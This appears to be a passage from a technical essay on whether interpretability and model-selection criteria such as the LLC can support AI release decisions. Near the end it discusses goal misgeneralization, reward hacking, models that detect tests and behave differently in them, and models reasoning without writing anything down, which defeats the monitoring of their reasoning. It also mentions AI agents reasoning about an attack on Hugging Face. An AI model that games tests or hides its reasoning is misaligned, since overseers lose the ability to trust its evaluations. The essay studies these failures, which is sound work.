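Enough queries will eventually separate two explanations whose expected errors differ even slightly. But if both predict every answer exactly, their scores differ by $C(e_1)-C(e_2)$ at every $n$. This difference doesn't grow with $n$ because a circuit has no free parameters to estimate, so its penalty lacks the $\log n$ in BIC. In Bayesian terms, the posterior odds between the two explanations equal the prior odds, so explanations can be unidentifiable in much the same way as parameters.

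*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* works through a minimal example. A network receives one bit. Two internal components, A and B, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. Three circuits reproduce the output perfectly: A alone, B alone, and both together. If the three have equal prior probabilities, each stays at 1/3 no matter how many ordinary inputs we try. A penalty on size eliminates the circuit with both components but leaves the other two tied, because swapping A and B does not change the network.

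An intervention breaks the tie. If we set A to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1. The circuit with B alone leaves out A, so it wrongly predicts 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the circuit with A alone. Only the circuit with both components survives, and the size penalty had rejected it. Adding new kinds of query can only reduce the number of perfect explanations, but in a large network nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates.

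### Counting the perfect explanations

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their first example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two input bits is 1. They searched for explanations in two directions.

Starting from circuits, the researchers ran every part of the network that connects inputs to output and kept those with perfect accuracy. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that matched its activations. Starting from algorithms, they took two logical formulas for XOR and looked for neurons that might carry out the intermediate steps. They tested each assignment of steps to neurons with interchange interventions, which involve recording an internal value during a run on one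 input, inserting it into a run on another, and checking whether the formula predicts the new output.

| What they counted in the XOR network | Number with a perfect score |
|---|---|
| Circuits | 85 |
| Gate readings per circuit, on average | 536 |
| Combinations of circuit and gate reading | 45,543 |
| Placements of the two formulas | 159 |

Both formulas had perfect placements, so even the interchange interventions did not determine which one the network uses. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that started from algorithms. No network had exactly one combination of circuit and gate reading. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the counts, but this effect leveled off after four gates. In a larger network that distinguished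 handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 perfect circuits.

Some of these explanations differ less than the counts suggest. For one circuit in another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 gate readings. Many of these readings agree on every neuron's value for every input and differ only in the name of a gate. For example, one neuron receives the NAND and the NOR of the two inputs, and we can read it either as the OR of these signals or as a copy of the first. The two readings differ only if NAND is 0 and NOR is 1, which never happens. If we count two readings as different only when they give some neuron different values on some input, the 24 reduce to six.

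The remaining six exist because each hidden neuron in this circuit has three activation levels, for zero, one and two active inputs. Interpreting the neuron as a binary gate requires a threshold between on and off, which can go in either gap between levels. Describing the neuron as a counter would be more accurate, but the search allowed only binary gates.

Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either. Méloux and colleagues could not single out one explanation by sparsity in their experiments, and they question whether one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different account of the computation.

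Exhaustive search is impossible for large networks, but *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same behavior. There are more than $10^{500}$ ways to choose 200 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges. With so many candidates, some very different sets of edges must add up to nearly the same output. If the network's answer scores well above the alternatives, these circuits give the same answer. The theorem shows that such circuits exist but not that discovery methods find them. The circuits' outputs also match only within a tolerance, so comparing output probabilities more precisely might still distinguish them.

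Experiments on pretrained language models found ties among small groups of neurons. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked three models two-step questions, such as one about *The Lion King* that leads through Simba to the answer Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question whose answer was the intermediate step. In 28 cases across the three models, this made the model prefer the intermediate step (Simba) to the correct answer (Scar).

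Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the model's preference. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had weakly preferred its original answer, but in 4 of the other 13. Yavuz chose the dividing line between weak and strong after seeing some of the results, so the link with strength of preference needs a new test.

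### One model, 15,840 analyses

Explanations can also disagree because analysts measure fit in different ways. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked whether two competent analysts would reach the same conclusion about how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" with the right name (Mary). Mahale varied seven choices: the objective used to find the circuit, the ablation method, the altered inputs that supply replacement signals, the faithfulness metric, the size threshold, the wording of the prompts and the random seed. Every option came from a published implementation.

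A fixed program turned each circuit into a claim of the kind that a company might file under the European Union's AI Act. Each claim identified the part of the network containing most of the circuit and described the circuit as sparse, moderate or distributed. Of the 15,840 combinations of settings, 52.3% produced no circuit that met the threshold, which left 7,561 claims. Two claims chosen at random disagreed 73.2% of the time. The most common claim (41.1%) was that the behavior comes from a distributed circuit mostly in the early layers. The second most common (28.5%) was that it comes from a sparse circuit mostly in the late layers.

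The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their edges, but differences in size explain much of this. Circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, and a circuit of 10 edges cannot share more than 0.1% with one of 10,000. Mahale's counts at each size imply that 47% of pairs differed in size by a factor of 25 or more, so those pairs could not have shared more than 4% of their edges, whichever edges the discovery methods selected.

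Size also accounts for much of the disagreement between claims, as Mahale's controls show.

| Claims compared | Pairs that disagree |
|---|---|
| All claims | 73.2% |
| Same random seed | 73.1% |
| Same ablation method | 70.1% |
| Same faithfulness metric | 59.4% |
| Size left out of the claim | 57.3% |
| Same circuit size | 27.5% |
| Same circuit size, and size left out of the claim | 27.1% |
| Random circuits, same circuit size | 42.3% |

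Without the size control, random circuits seemed more consistent than discovered ones, with 67.7% of pairs disagreeing. This is because a random circuit of 1,000 edges or more touches every component of the network and always leads to the same claim. At equal sizes, discovered circuits disagreed less than random ones, so the discovery methods find real structure.

The 27.5% figure, however, understates how inconsistent the methods are for small circuits. All the discovered circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges also led to a single claim, and they account for a large share of the same-size pairs. At each smaller size, 34% to 58% of pairs led to different claims.

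These disagreements are between imperfect explanations. Accuracy on the task rose with circuit size from 51% to 95%, so the smallest circuits did little better than guessing between the two names. They passed because each analysis applied its own metric, and some metrics were much stricter than others. One rejected almost no circuits, while another rejected 78%. Mahale's result therefore shows how much the choice of criterion matters, whereas Méloux and colleagues show that the choice between explanations can remain undecided even after the criterion is fixed. Mahale studied only one model and one task, but has registered a plan to repeat the study on Pythia-160m.

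### Comparing a circuit with chance

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three properties of an ideal circuit into statistical tests:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full network should outscore each other about equally often.
- **Independence.** After we remove the circuit, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to that of the full network.
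- **Minimality.** Removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant edge that we added at random.

They applied the tests to six known circuits. Two came from networks that researchers had built to run a specified program, so the correct circuits were known. Both passed all three tests. A circuit for continuing repeated text passed independence and minimality, and one for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. Two circuits in GPT-2 small failed all three tests. One was for the name-completion task that Mahale later used, and the other was for choosing a year later than a given one. Half the edges in the later-year circuit were unnecessary.

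Another test measures how large a random circuit must be to match the proposed circuit's faithfulness. This test nearly reversed the order. The two GPT-2 circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, while the text-repetition and documentation circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 30%. These results are hard to compare because the text-repetition and documentation circuits came from tiny transformers, where a random circuit is more likely to include the proposed one.

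The tests can expose a poor circuit, but they are not designed to choose between two good ones. The equivalence test measures how often the circuit scores lower than the network, not how much lower. A circuit that scores 0.001 lower on every example fails, while one with large errors in both directions can pass. A circuit passes the equivalence or independence test when the test finds no significant difference or dependence, so a circuit can also pass because there is too little data. Shi and colleagues did not study how often this happens.

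The baseline also affects what a good score means. In another experiment, Yavuz set 12 selected neurons to zero while a model answered questions about capital cities. The model's preference for the right answer fell by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from other capital-city questions changed almost nothing. The selected neurons affected the answer, but Yavuz found no evidence that they carried information about the particular question.

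*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends repeating an analysis of a trained network on networks with random weights. Its example uses simple classifiers trained to distinguish positive from negative film reviews using the internal activations of BERT, a Google language model. The classifiers beat guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than classifiers trained on the activations of 100 randomly initialized copies of BERT.

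### Description length for sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers hope each feature will correspond to a recognizable concept. They usually prefer autoencoders that use few features at a time, but this criterion alone favors a huge dictionary with a separate entry for every case.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose choosing the autoencoder with the shortest description among those with the same reconstruction error. (The code linked to λ described a data set using a network, while this one describes the network's activations.) If an input activates $k$ features from a dictionary of $D$, and each active value takes $B$ bits, the description needs at most about

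$$k\,(B+\log_2 D)\ \text{bits}.$$

One autoencoder for GPT-2 small activates 65 of its 25,000 features on a typical token. Describing them takes 1,405 bits per token, at 7 bits for each feature's value plus the bits needed to identify the feature. Sending all 768 original activations at the same precision would take 5,376 bits. A dictionary could instead have an entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, so that only one feature is ever active. The paper's formula then gives 2,006 bits, 7 for the value and 1,999 to identify the feature. The paper reports 13,993 bits because it multiplies these two terms instead of adding them.

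The autoencoder still has the shortest description, but the comparison isn't at equal fit, since the autoencoder captures only 93% of the variance in the activations and the alternatives are exact. The comparison also leaves out the autoencoder's dictionary, which takes about 134 million bits at 7 bits per number. The autoencoder saves that many bits, compared with sending the activations directly, after about 34,000 tokens. A dictionary of every possible text would never save enough bits to make up for its own size.

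Ayonrinde and colleagues made a fairer comparison on images of handwritten digits, using autoencoders that all had the same error on test images. The autoencoder with the shortest description had features resembling pen strokes. In autoencoders with more active features, the features resembled small fragments or spots, and in those with fewer, they resembled nearly complete digits. The researchers judged the stroke-like features more meaningful by looking at them, but did not test whether shorter descriptions helped anyone predict or change a network's behavior.

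We can also use description length to decide whether a combination of two features should have its own entry. Suppose features A and B are each active 10% of the time. Encoding them separately takes 0.94 bits per input. If A and B are independent, replacing them with three entries (A only, B only, and both) raises this to 0.95 bits, so the extra entry isn't worthwhile. If they occur together 8% of the time, the three entries take only 0.69 bits. Three entries would look better in both cases if we only counted active features.

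### Proofs that use an explanation

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues score an explanation by how much it helps to prove that a network performs well. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Their explanation is that the network gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as it would give a number one smaller, and copies the number it attends to most.

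We can prove the accuracy of such a network by running all 16.8 million possible inputs. An explanation allows a shorter proof because it shows which cases we can treat together. The proof must still assume that the parts of the network the explanation leaves out lower the accuracy as much as they could. A less faithful explanation makes this worst case worse, so the proof guarantees a lower accuracy. The table shows four of the 102 proof strategies, with averages over the 151 networks.

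| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Treat the network's separate paths one at a time | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the explanation in more detail | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder bound on combined errors | about 2 million | 34.9% |

The results support a link between faithfulness and guaranteed accuracy. Some proofs simplified the attention calculation to a single pattern. Among proofs of the same kind, the guarantee tended to be higher for networks that fit this pattern more closely. For the kind with the clearest trend, closeness of fit explained 41% of the variation in the guarantee.

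The last two rows of the table, however, show that the guarantee also depends on the skill of whoever writes the proof. The networks and the number of operations are the same in both rows, but a better way of combining error terms doubles the guarantee. The method also gives no rule for weighing a proof's length against the accuracy it guarantees, so if one proof is shorter and another gives a better guarantee, the ranking depends on which we value more.

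*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used compact proofs to check a new explanation of networks trained on a type of algebra problem. Earlier papers had already claimed to explain these networks. The proofs gave useful guarantees for a large fraction of the networks. Many of the networks without a guarantee didn't fit the explanation, so a failed proof can help find where an explanation doesn't apply. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for any explanation of a mechanism, because more accurate explanations give stronger guarantees and simpler ones give shorter proofs.

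The main obstacle is network size. Gross and colleagues found that a bound can guarantee nothing when it has to allow for small unexplained errors adding up in the worst case, even if the actual errors are tiny. Their transformers had only one layer and one attention head. In a deep network, the bound would have to allow for errors combining across many layers.

### Whether the ties matter

Different circuits may be different pieces of one mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using a copying task with common or rare words. The circuits had different edges, but a circuit extracted from one group of words generally worked on the other groups too. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same tests detected a difference between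 mechanisms in small transformers that had learned two separate rules, so it is less likely that they missed such a difference in the Pythia models.

Mahale replies that the circuits in the GPT-2 study were not interchangeable. Cohen's kappa measures how much two circuits agree, beyond chance, about which examples they get right. It was only 0.015, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance. But a low kappa doesn't show that two accurate circuits use different mechanisms. Two circuits that are each right 95% of the time would agree on about 90% of examples even if their mistakes were unrelated, and the largest circuits agreed on 92%. Their low kappa means that they made different mistakes. Among the smallest circuits, kappa was low mostly because they could not do the task.

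Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the discovery method fixed and changed the input words, while Mahale changed the method. So circuits found by one method can be equivalent even if circuits found by different published methods are not.

Explanations can also differ because they describe the network at different levels. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that an interpretation depends on the variables we choose to describe, so there cannot be only one. For example, both binary readings of the neuron that counts active inputs are correct but incomplete. Differences in level do not explain every conflict that Méloux and colleagues found. They deliberately compared explanations at the same level, and the placements of the two XOR formulas still attribute different intermediate steps to the same network.

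Méloux and colleagues also consider the view that an explanation needs only to be useful for prediction or control. Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics are a precedent from physics, since they describe motion in different terms but make identical predictions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* largely shares this view, but recommends reporting every explanation that fits equally well instead of picking one.

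On this view, a tie is harmless as long as the tied explanations give the same predictions about everything we plan to do with the network. In the example with two copying components, the explanations "A alone" and "B alone" predict the output equally well. But if someone relies on the first and disables A to stop the behavior, B will still produce it.

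## What a safety decision needs from a ranking

Disabling component A to stop a behavior is a safety decision, and it goes wrong if the explanation behind it leaves out component B. A developer who decides which of two trained networks to release, or whether to release either, runs a similar risk on a larger scale. A score can support that decision only if it meets four requirements:

- It has to bear on the inputs that the network will meet in use, not only on inputs like those in training.
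- Rare but severe failures have to change it noticeably.
- It needs an error rate, so that the developer knows how often it puts two networks in the wrong order.
- It has to remain informative when developers train and select networks to do well on it.

No criterion covered so far meets all four. Held-out testing doesn't either, but its shortcomings are easier to measure.

### Rare failures disappear in an average

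Criteria based on log-likelihood add up or average the losses on many examples. Suppose a network works well except on one input in a million, where its loss is 10 nats higher. This raises its mean loss by only 0.00001 nats. Suppose also that the difference between its loss and another network's on the same example varies for ordinary reasons, with a standard deviation of 0.1 nats. A difference of 0.00001 nats in mean loss would then equal two standard errors only with about 400 million held-out examples.

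Free energy has the same weakness. A million training examples would contain one such input on average, and failing on it would raise the free energy by 10 nats. At that sample size, reducing λ by 0.7 lowers the free energy by about the same amount, so a network with the failure and a λ lower by 1 could score better than a network without the failure. We could give severe failures more weight in the loss, but this helps only if the data contain them.

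Counting failures directly works better. If a network fails on a fraction $p$ of inputs, it passes $N$ independent tests with probability about $e^{-pN}$. This probability is 5% when $pN=3$, so $N$ tests without a failure rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about $3/N$. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the rate could still be 3 in 10,000. A network that fails on one input in a million would pass all 10,000 tests 99% of the time. Showing that the failure rate is at most one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure, each with a reliable way to recognize a failure.

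The bound also covers only inputs like those in the tests. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024), a program document from a British government research agency, describes a simple rule under which a model is released to the public if the share of unsafe answers in an evaluation stays below a threshold. It objects that an evaluation can reveal problems but gives very little confidence that there are none, because users may prompt the model in ways that the testers didn't. A user looking for a failure may also find a one-in-a-million input on purpose.

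### Long odds from a noisy estimate

Scores on the free-energy scale can look far more certain than they are. Suppose that two networks have the same architecture and the same training loss, with $n=1{,}000{,}000$ training examples. Their LLC estimates are 120 and 100, each with a standard error of 15. The estimated difference in free energy is

$$(120-100)\log 1{,}000{,}000\approx 276\ \text{nats}$$

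in favor of the network with the lower LLC. At face value, this means odds of about $10^{120}$ to 1. But the standard error of the difference is $15\sqrt2\,\log 1{,}000{,}000$, or about 293 nats. The estimate is therefore only 0.94 standard errors from zero. If the errors are independent and normal, and we know nothing else about the two networks, there is a 17% chance that the true difference points the other way.

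The factor $\log n$ multiplies the error as well as the estimate, so a larger training set makes the odds more extreme without making the ranking more reliable. Three times as many sampling runs would reduce the 17% to about 5%, if all the error comes from sampling. More runs would not remove a bias that affects one network more than the other, like those in the tests on deep linear networks.

Even if we knew the difference was exactly 20, we could infer little from it about behavior. The odds are the ratio of the posterior probabilities of the two regions of parameter space, not the probability that either network is safe.

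### Equal loss, different mechanisms

The requirement about the inputs a model receives in use is the hardest to meet. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) describes the difficulty in terms of a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the true objective. A learning proxy includes a loss function and a data distribution, and either can differ from what we care about. A cow detector that relies on grass in the background may pass every test on photographs of cows in fields but miss a cow on sand.

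The same problem can lead an agent to competently pursue the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. In the standard example, which Levine describes, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game where the coin was always at the right end of the level. When they moved the coin, they found that the agent had learned to go right. Testing on held-out levels with the coin in its usual place could not have revealed this, because going right also reaches the coin there. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) reproduces the effect in language models, which learn to prefer option A after training on questions where it is always the correct answer.

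A linear policy shows how small a detail can decide between the two goals. Suppose that the agent's input consists of a constant $k$ and the signed distance $d$ to the coin, which is positive when the coin is to the right. In training, $d$ ranges from 1 to 9 squares, and the correct move is always right. Gradient descent on the logistic loss tends toward the weights that give the largest margin for their length. Here these weights are proportional to $(k,1)$, so the agent's score for moving right is proportional to

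$$k^2+d.$$

When the coin is five squares to the left, $d=-5$. With $k=1$ the score is −4, and the agent moves left, toward the coin. With $k=3$ the score is 4, and the agent moves right, away from the coin. Both agents make the correct move on every training input, and both training losses approach zero. Levine states the general result for linear policies that the outcome depends on the encoding of the input, not on the random initial weights.

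The LLC cannot detect some differences of this kind even in principle. Suppose a network has a hidden unit that is inactive on every training input but becomes active on certain inputs in use. Small changes to the unit's weights don't change the loss on the training distribution, so the unit adds nothing to the LLC. The network therefore has the same LLC whether the unit triggers harmful behavior or has an output weight of zero. Sharpness has the same limitation because it also depends only on how the loss changes with the weights.

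The LLC may distinguish a mechanism that does affect the loss, but a network with the wrong goal can have a lower LLC. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained networks to steer a mouse to a piece of cheese in an 11 by 11 grid. Here the LLC describes the landscape of regret, the shortfall from the best possible reward, instead of the loss. In the runs summarized below, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random place in the rest. Most of these runs passed through three stages.

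| What the mouse does | Average LLC estimate | Standard deviation over 25 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Moves up or left at random | 28 | 6 |
| Heads for the corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
| Heads for the cheese | 329 | 85 |

If the estimates are roughly normal, a randomly chosen network from the last stage would have a higher LLC estimate than one from the middle stage about 98% of the time. The ranking is therefore quite reliable, but choosing the network with the lower estimate would almost always mean choosing a mouse that heads for the corner.

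The two policies differ in regret because the corner-seeking mouse misses rewards during training, so its regret already shows that something is wrong. But if the cheese is always in the corner, both policies earn the full reward. Elliott and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which agents trained that way sought the corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. They also found that the LLC estimate fell gradually late in the last stage while the policy hardly changed, so a change in the estimate need not mean a change in behavior.

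### Changing the data to favor one mechanism

When two mechanisms fit the training data equally well, changing the data might make one of them more likely. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) tested this with small transformers that classify bracket strings as correctly nested or not. The training data left out strings such as "())(", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are not correctly nested. Two rules therefore fit the data perfectly. Nested checks the order of the brackets, while Equal-Count only compares the numbers. The left-out strings show which rule a network has learned, because Nested rejects them and Equal-Count accepts them.

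The posterior favors the solution with the lower LLC when losses are equal, so Wang and Murfet looked for training strings that would raise the LLC of one rule more than that of the other. They sampled around networks that had learned each rule, as in LLC estimation. For a string $z$ with loss $\ell_z(w)$, they estimated the effect of giving it more weight by its susceptibility,

$$\chi_z=-\mathrm{Cov}\left[L(w)-L(w^*),\ \ell_z(w)-L(w)\right],$$

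where the covariance is over the sampled weights. A positive value means that more weight on $z$ should raise the LLC of that solution. Strings with a much higher value for one rule than for the other are the ones to add.

Wang and Murfet made two modified data sets by generating more strings like those with the largest differences. Both rules reject all the added strings, so both still fit the data perfectly. They then trained 100 new networks on each data set.

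| Training data | Intended effect | Measured effect on the LLC | Mean accuracy on left-out strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 0.310 |
| Extra strings that are nested except for two surplus closing brackets | Raise the LLC of Nested | Rose for Nested, hardly changed for Equal-Count | 0.004 |
| Extra strings with nearly equal counts | Raise the LLC of Equal-Count | Fell for both, most for Nested | 0.497 |

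The drop from 0.310 to 0.004 is large. Every network trained on the first modified data set learned Equal-Count, although the added strings don't distinguish between the rules. The second data set moved the networks toward Nested, as Wang and Murfet wanted, but not in the way they had designed. They suggest that their calculation, which assumes very small changes to the data, may not hold for changes this large. Guessing would also get both directions right one time in four, so more data sets would test the method better.

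Before Wang and Murfet could use the method, they had to know which rule each network had learned, which they determined from the left-out strings. A developer who has such strings can test a network on them directly or add them to the training data. The experiment therefore supports the LLC as a guide to which solution training will favor, but it doesn't provide a way to detect an unsuspected shortcut.

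*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) applied the same idea to a 9-billion-parameter reward model. A reward model scores answers during the training of a language model, and this one gave higher scores to long, heavily formatted answers. The researchers reweighted its 74,508 training comparisons to change its losses on a benchmark, without targeting the LLC. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on comparisons where length and formatting favored the wrong answer, and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% where they favored the right one. Overall accuracy fell by only 0.4 percentage points.

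The overall figure left out a serious side effect on safety-related questions that a model should answer instead of refusing. On those where length and formatting favored the right answer, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues traced most of the damage to a small class of training comparisons in which the rejected answer was a short refusal, and confirmed this with an ablation. They found the drop because the benchmark reports these questions separately, and a developer who had optimized and checked only the overall score would have missed it.

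### Whether a simpler network is a safer one

The best argument for studying λ starts from the limits of testing. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that two networks can perform equally well on the training set but compute their outputs in essentially different ways, and so generalize differently. It concludes that standard testing cannot provide assurance for widely deployed, generally intelligent systems. To remedy this, it proposes a statistical theory that connects structure in the data to the network's internal structure and its behavior on new inputs. λ is a natural candidate for part of that theory because it can differ between networks with the same training loss.

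Levine objects that nothing in the theory implies that the solution with the smallest λ does what we intended. It may use a shortcut that works only on the training distribution. In the modular addition experiment, the solution that generalizes had the lower LLC estimate, but in the cheese game the policy with the intended goal had the highest. A developer would need to know which case applies before using the LLC to choose a network, and that requires evidence about behavior outside the training distribution.

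Researchers could use sudden changes in the estimated LLC during training to decide when to run extra tests, whether or not a lower LLC is safer. Levine describes such changes, which seem to occur when a network forms a new internal structure. The evidence so far comes mostly from small networks. The gradual decline in the cheese experiment suggests there would be false alarms, and a dormant mechanism might cause no change at all.

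In September 2026, Levine posed three open problems that would help to settle these questions:

- In a small network that adds numbers modulo $p$, do the exact fits with the lowest LLC always use a single frequency in each active neuron? If so, geometric simplicity would lead to a mechanism that people can read from the weights. The smallest interesting case has $p=5$ and nine hidden neurons.
- As a deep linear network learns in stages, does a suitable version of the LLC rise each time the loss falls? The usual definition requires a local minimum, but training pauses at saddle points, so part of the problem is to find the right definition.
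- In a one-dimensional version of the coin game, how likely is a small network to learn "go right" if the coin is in a random place in a given fraction of training episodes? The answer is unknown even for networks with two hidden units.

None of these problems appears to have a published solution as of early December 2026, although one may reach their online repository before it appears in a paper. Two recent results come close. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that training a single neuron on modular addition need not produce a single frequency. But it concerns the course of training, not the LLC, and one neuron cannot fit the whole addition table. Elliott and colleagues observed the LLC rising as regret fell, which matches the pattern in the second problem, but they did not prove that this happens in deep linear networks.

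### The criteria against the requirements

Most of the classical and singular criteria score a whole model instead of one trained network, so the table lists what each kind of evidence could contribute to whatever comparison it allows. The last column gives one way to improve the result without making the network safer.

| Evidence | Inputs it covers | Rare severe failures | Error rate | How to game it |
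|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIC, BIC | Like the training data | Lost in the total | None valid for singular models | Remove redundant parameters |
| WAIC, WBIC, sBIC, Laplace scores | Like the training data | Lost in the total | Sampling error at best | Change the prior |
| IIC | The training data | Lost in the total | Numerical error only | Change the regularizer |
| LLC, sharpness | Like the training data | Almost no effect | Spread across runs, which misses bias | Rescale the weights |
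| Circuits | Inputs and interventions that the analyst chose | Only if the analyst tried them | Depends on the test | Choose a lenient metric |
| Compact proofs | Every input in the proof's scope | Only if the guarantee is near 100% | None needed | Define failure too narrowly |
| Held-out tests | Like the test data | Rates above about 3/N | Simple | Train or select on the tests |

A developer can improve several of these scores without changing any of the network's outputs. In the earlier ReLU example, rescaling two weights reduced the LLC estimate from 0.45 to 0.08. Even if a regulator fixed the parameterization, the prior and the sampler settings in advance, a developer could still train many networks and submit the one with the best score. If 20 networks all have a true LLC of 100, and the estimates have a standard error of 15, the lowest estimate will be about 72 on average.

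One advantage of explanations is that an intervention can put a network into states that ordinary inputs don't produce. But published methods often disagree about the same behavior. Compact proofs are the only entry that covers inputs nobody has tried, and so far they work only for very small networks. Even a guarantee of 95% accuracy allows failure on one input in 20.

Held-out tests are also vulnerable to optimization. *Alignment via Generalization* notes that more capable models can exploit subtler gaps between a proxy and the true objective, so a test that was good enough for one model may not be for the next. The paper makes an exception for proving a precisely stated theorem with a sound proof checker, because passing that test is the goal. A gap can still open there, as in Levine's example of a tool that correctly proves a weaker statement than the mathematician intended.

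### What release decisions rest on now

Levine describes a general sequence in which developers define the behavior they want, choose a way to measure it, train the system, test it and then deploy it, so the last check before release is a test of behavior. Levine's theorem-proving tool could pass that test because the withheld problems reuse forms and substitutions from the training examples. It could still fail on cases that were rare in training, such as a zero denominator.

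Developers also read the reasoning that models write out as they work. Levine notes that investigators of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, relied on transcripts of AI agents reasoning about how to carry it out. But newer models can increasingly reason without writing anything down, which makes this monitoring less dependable.

Tests of behavior would also lose value if a model could detect tests and behaved differently in them, because the $3/N$ bound holds only if behavior in tests is representative of behavior in use. Suppose a model detected the test in 90% of cases, and we trusted only the other 10%. Then 10,000 tests without a failure would count as 1,000, and the bound on the failure rate would rise from 0.03% to 0.3%.

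No developer or regulator appears to use an information criterion or an LLC estimate to decide whether to release a model. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI)'s Alignment Project raises the research question of whether measurements such as the LLC and training loss might distinguish training runs with different outcomes, such as memorizing versus generalizing, or harmless versus deceptive behavior.
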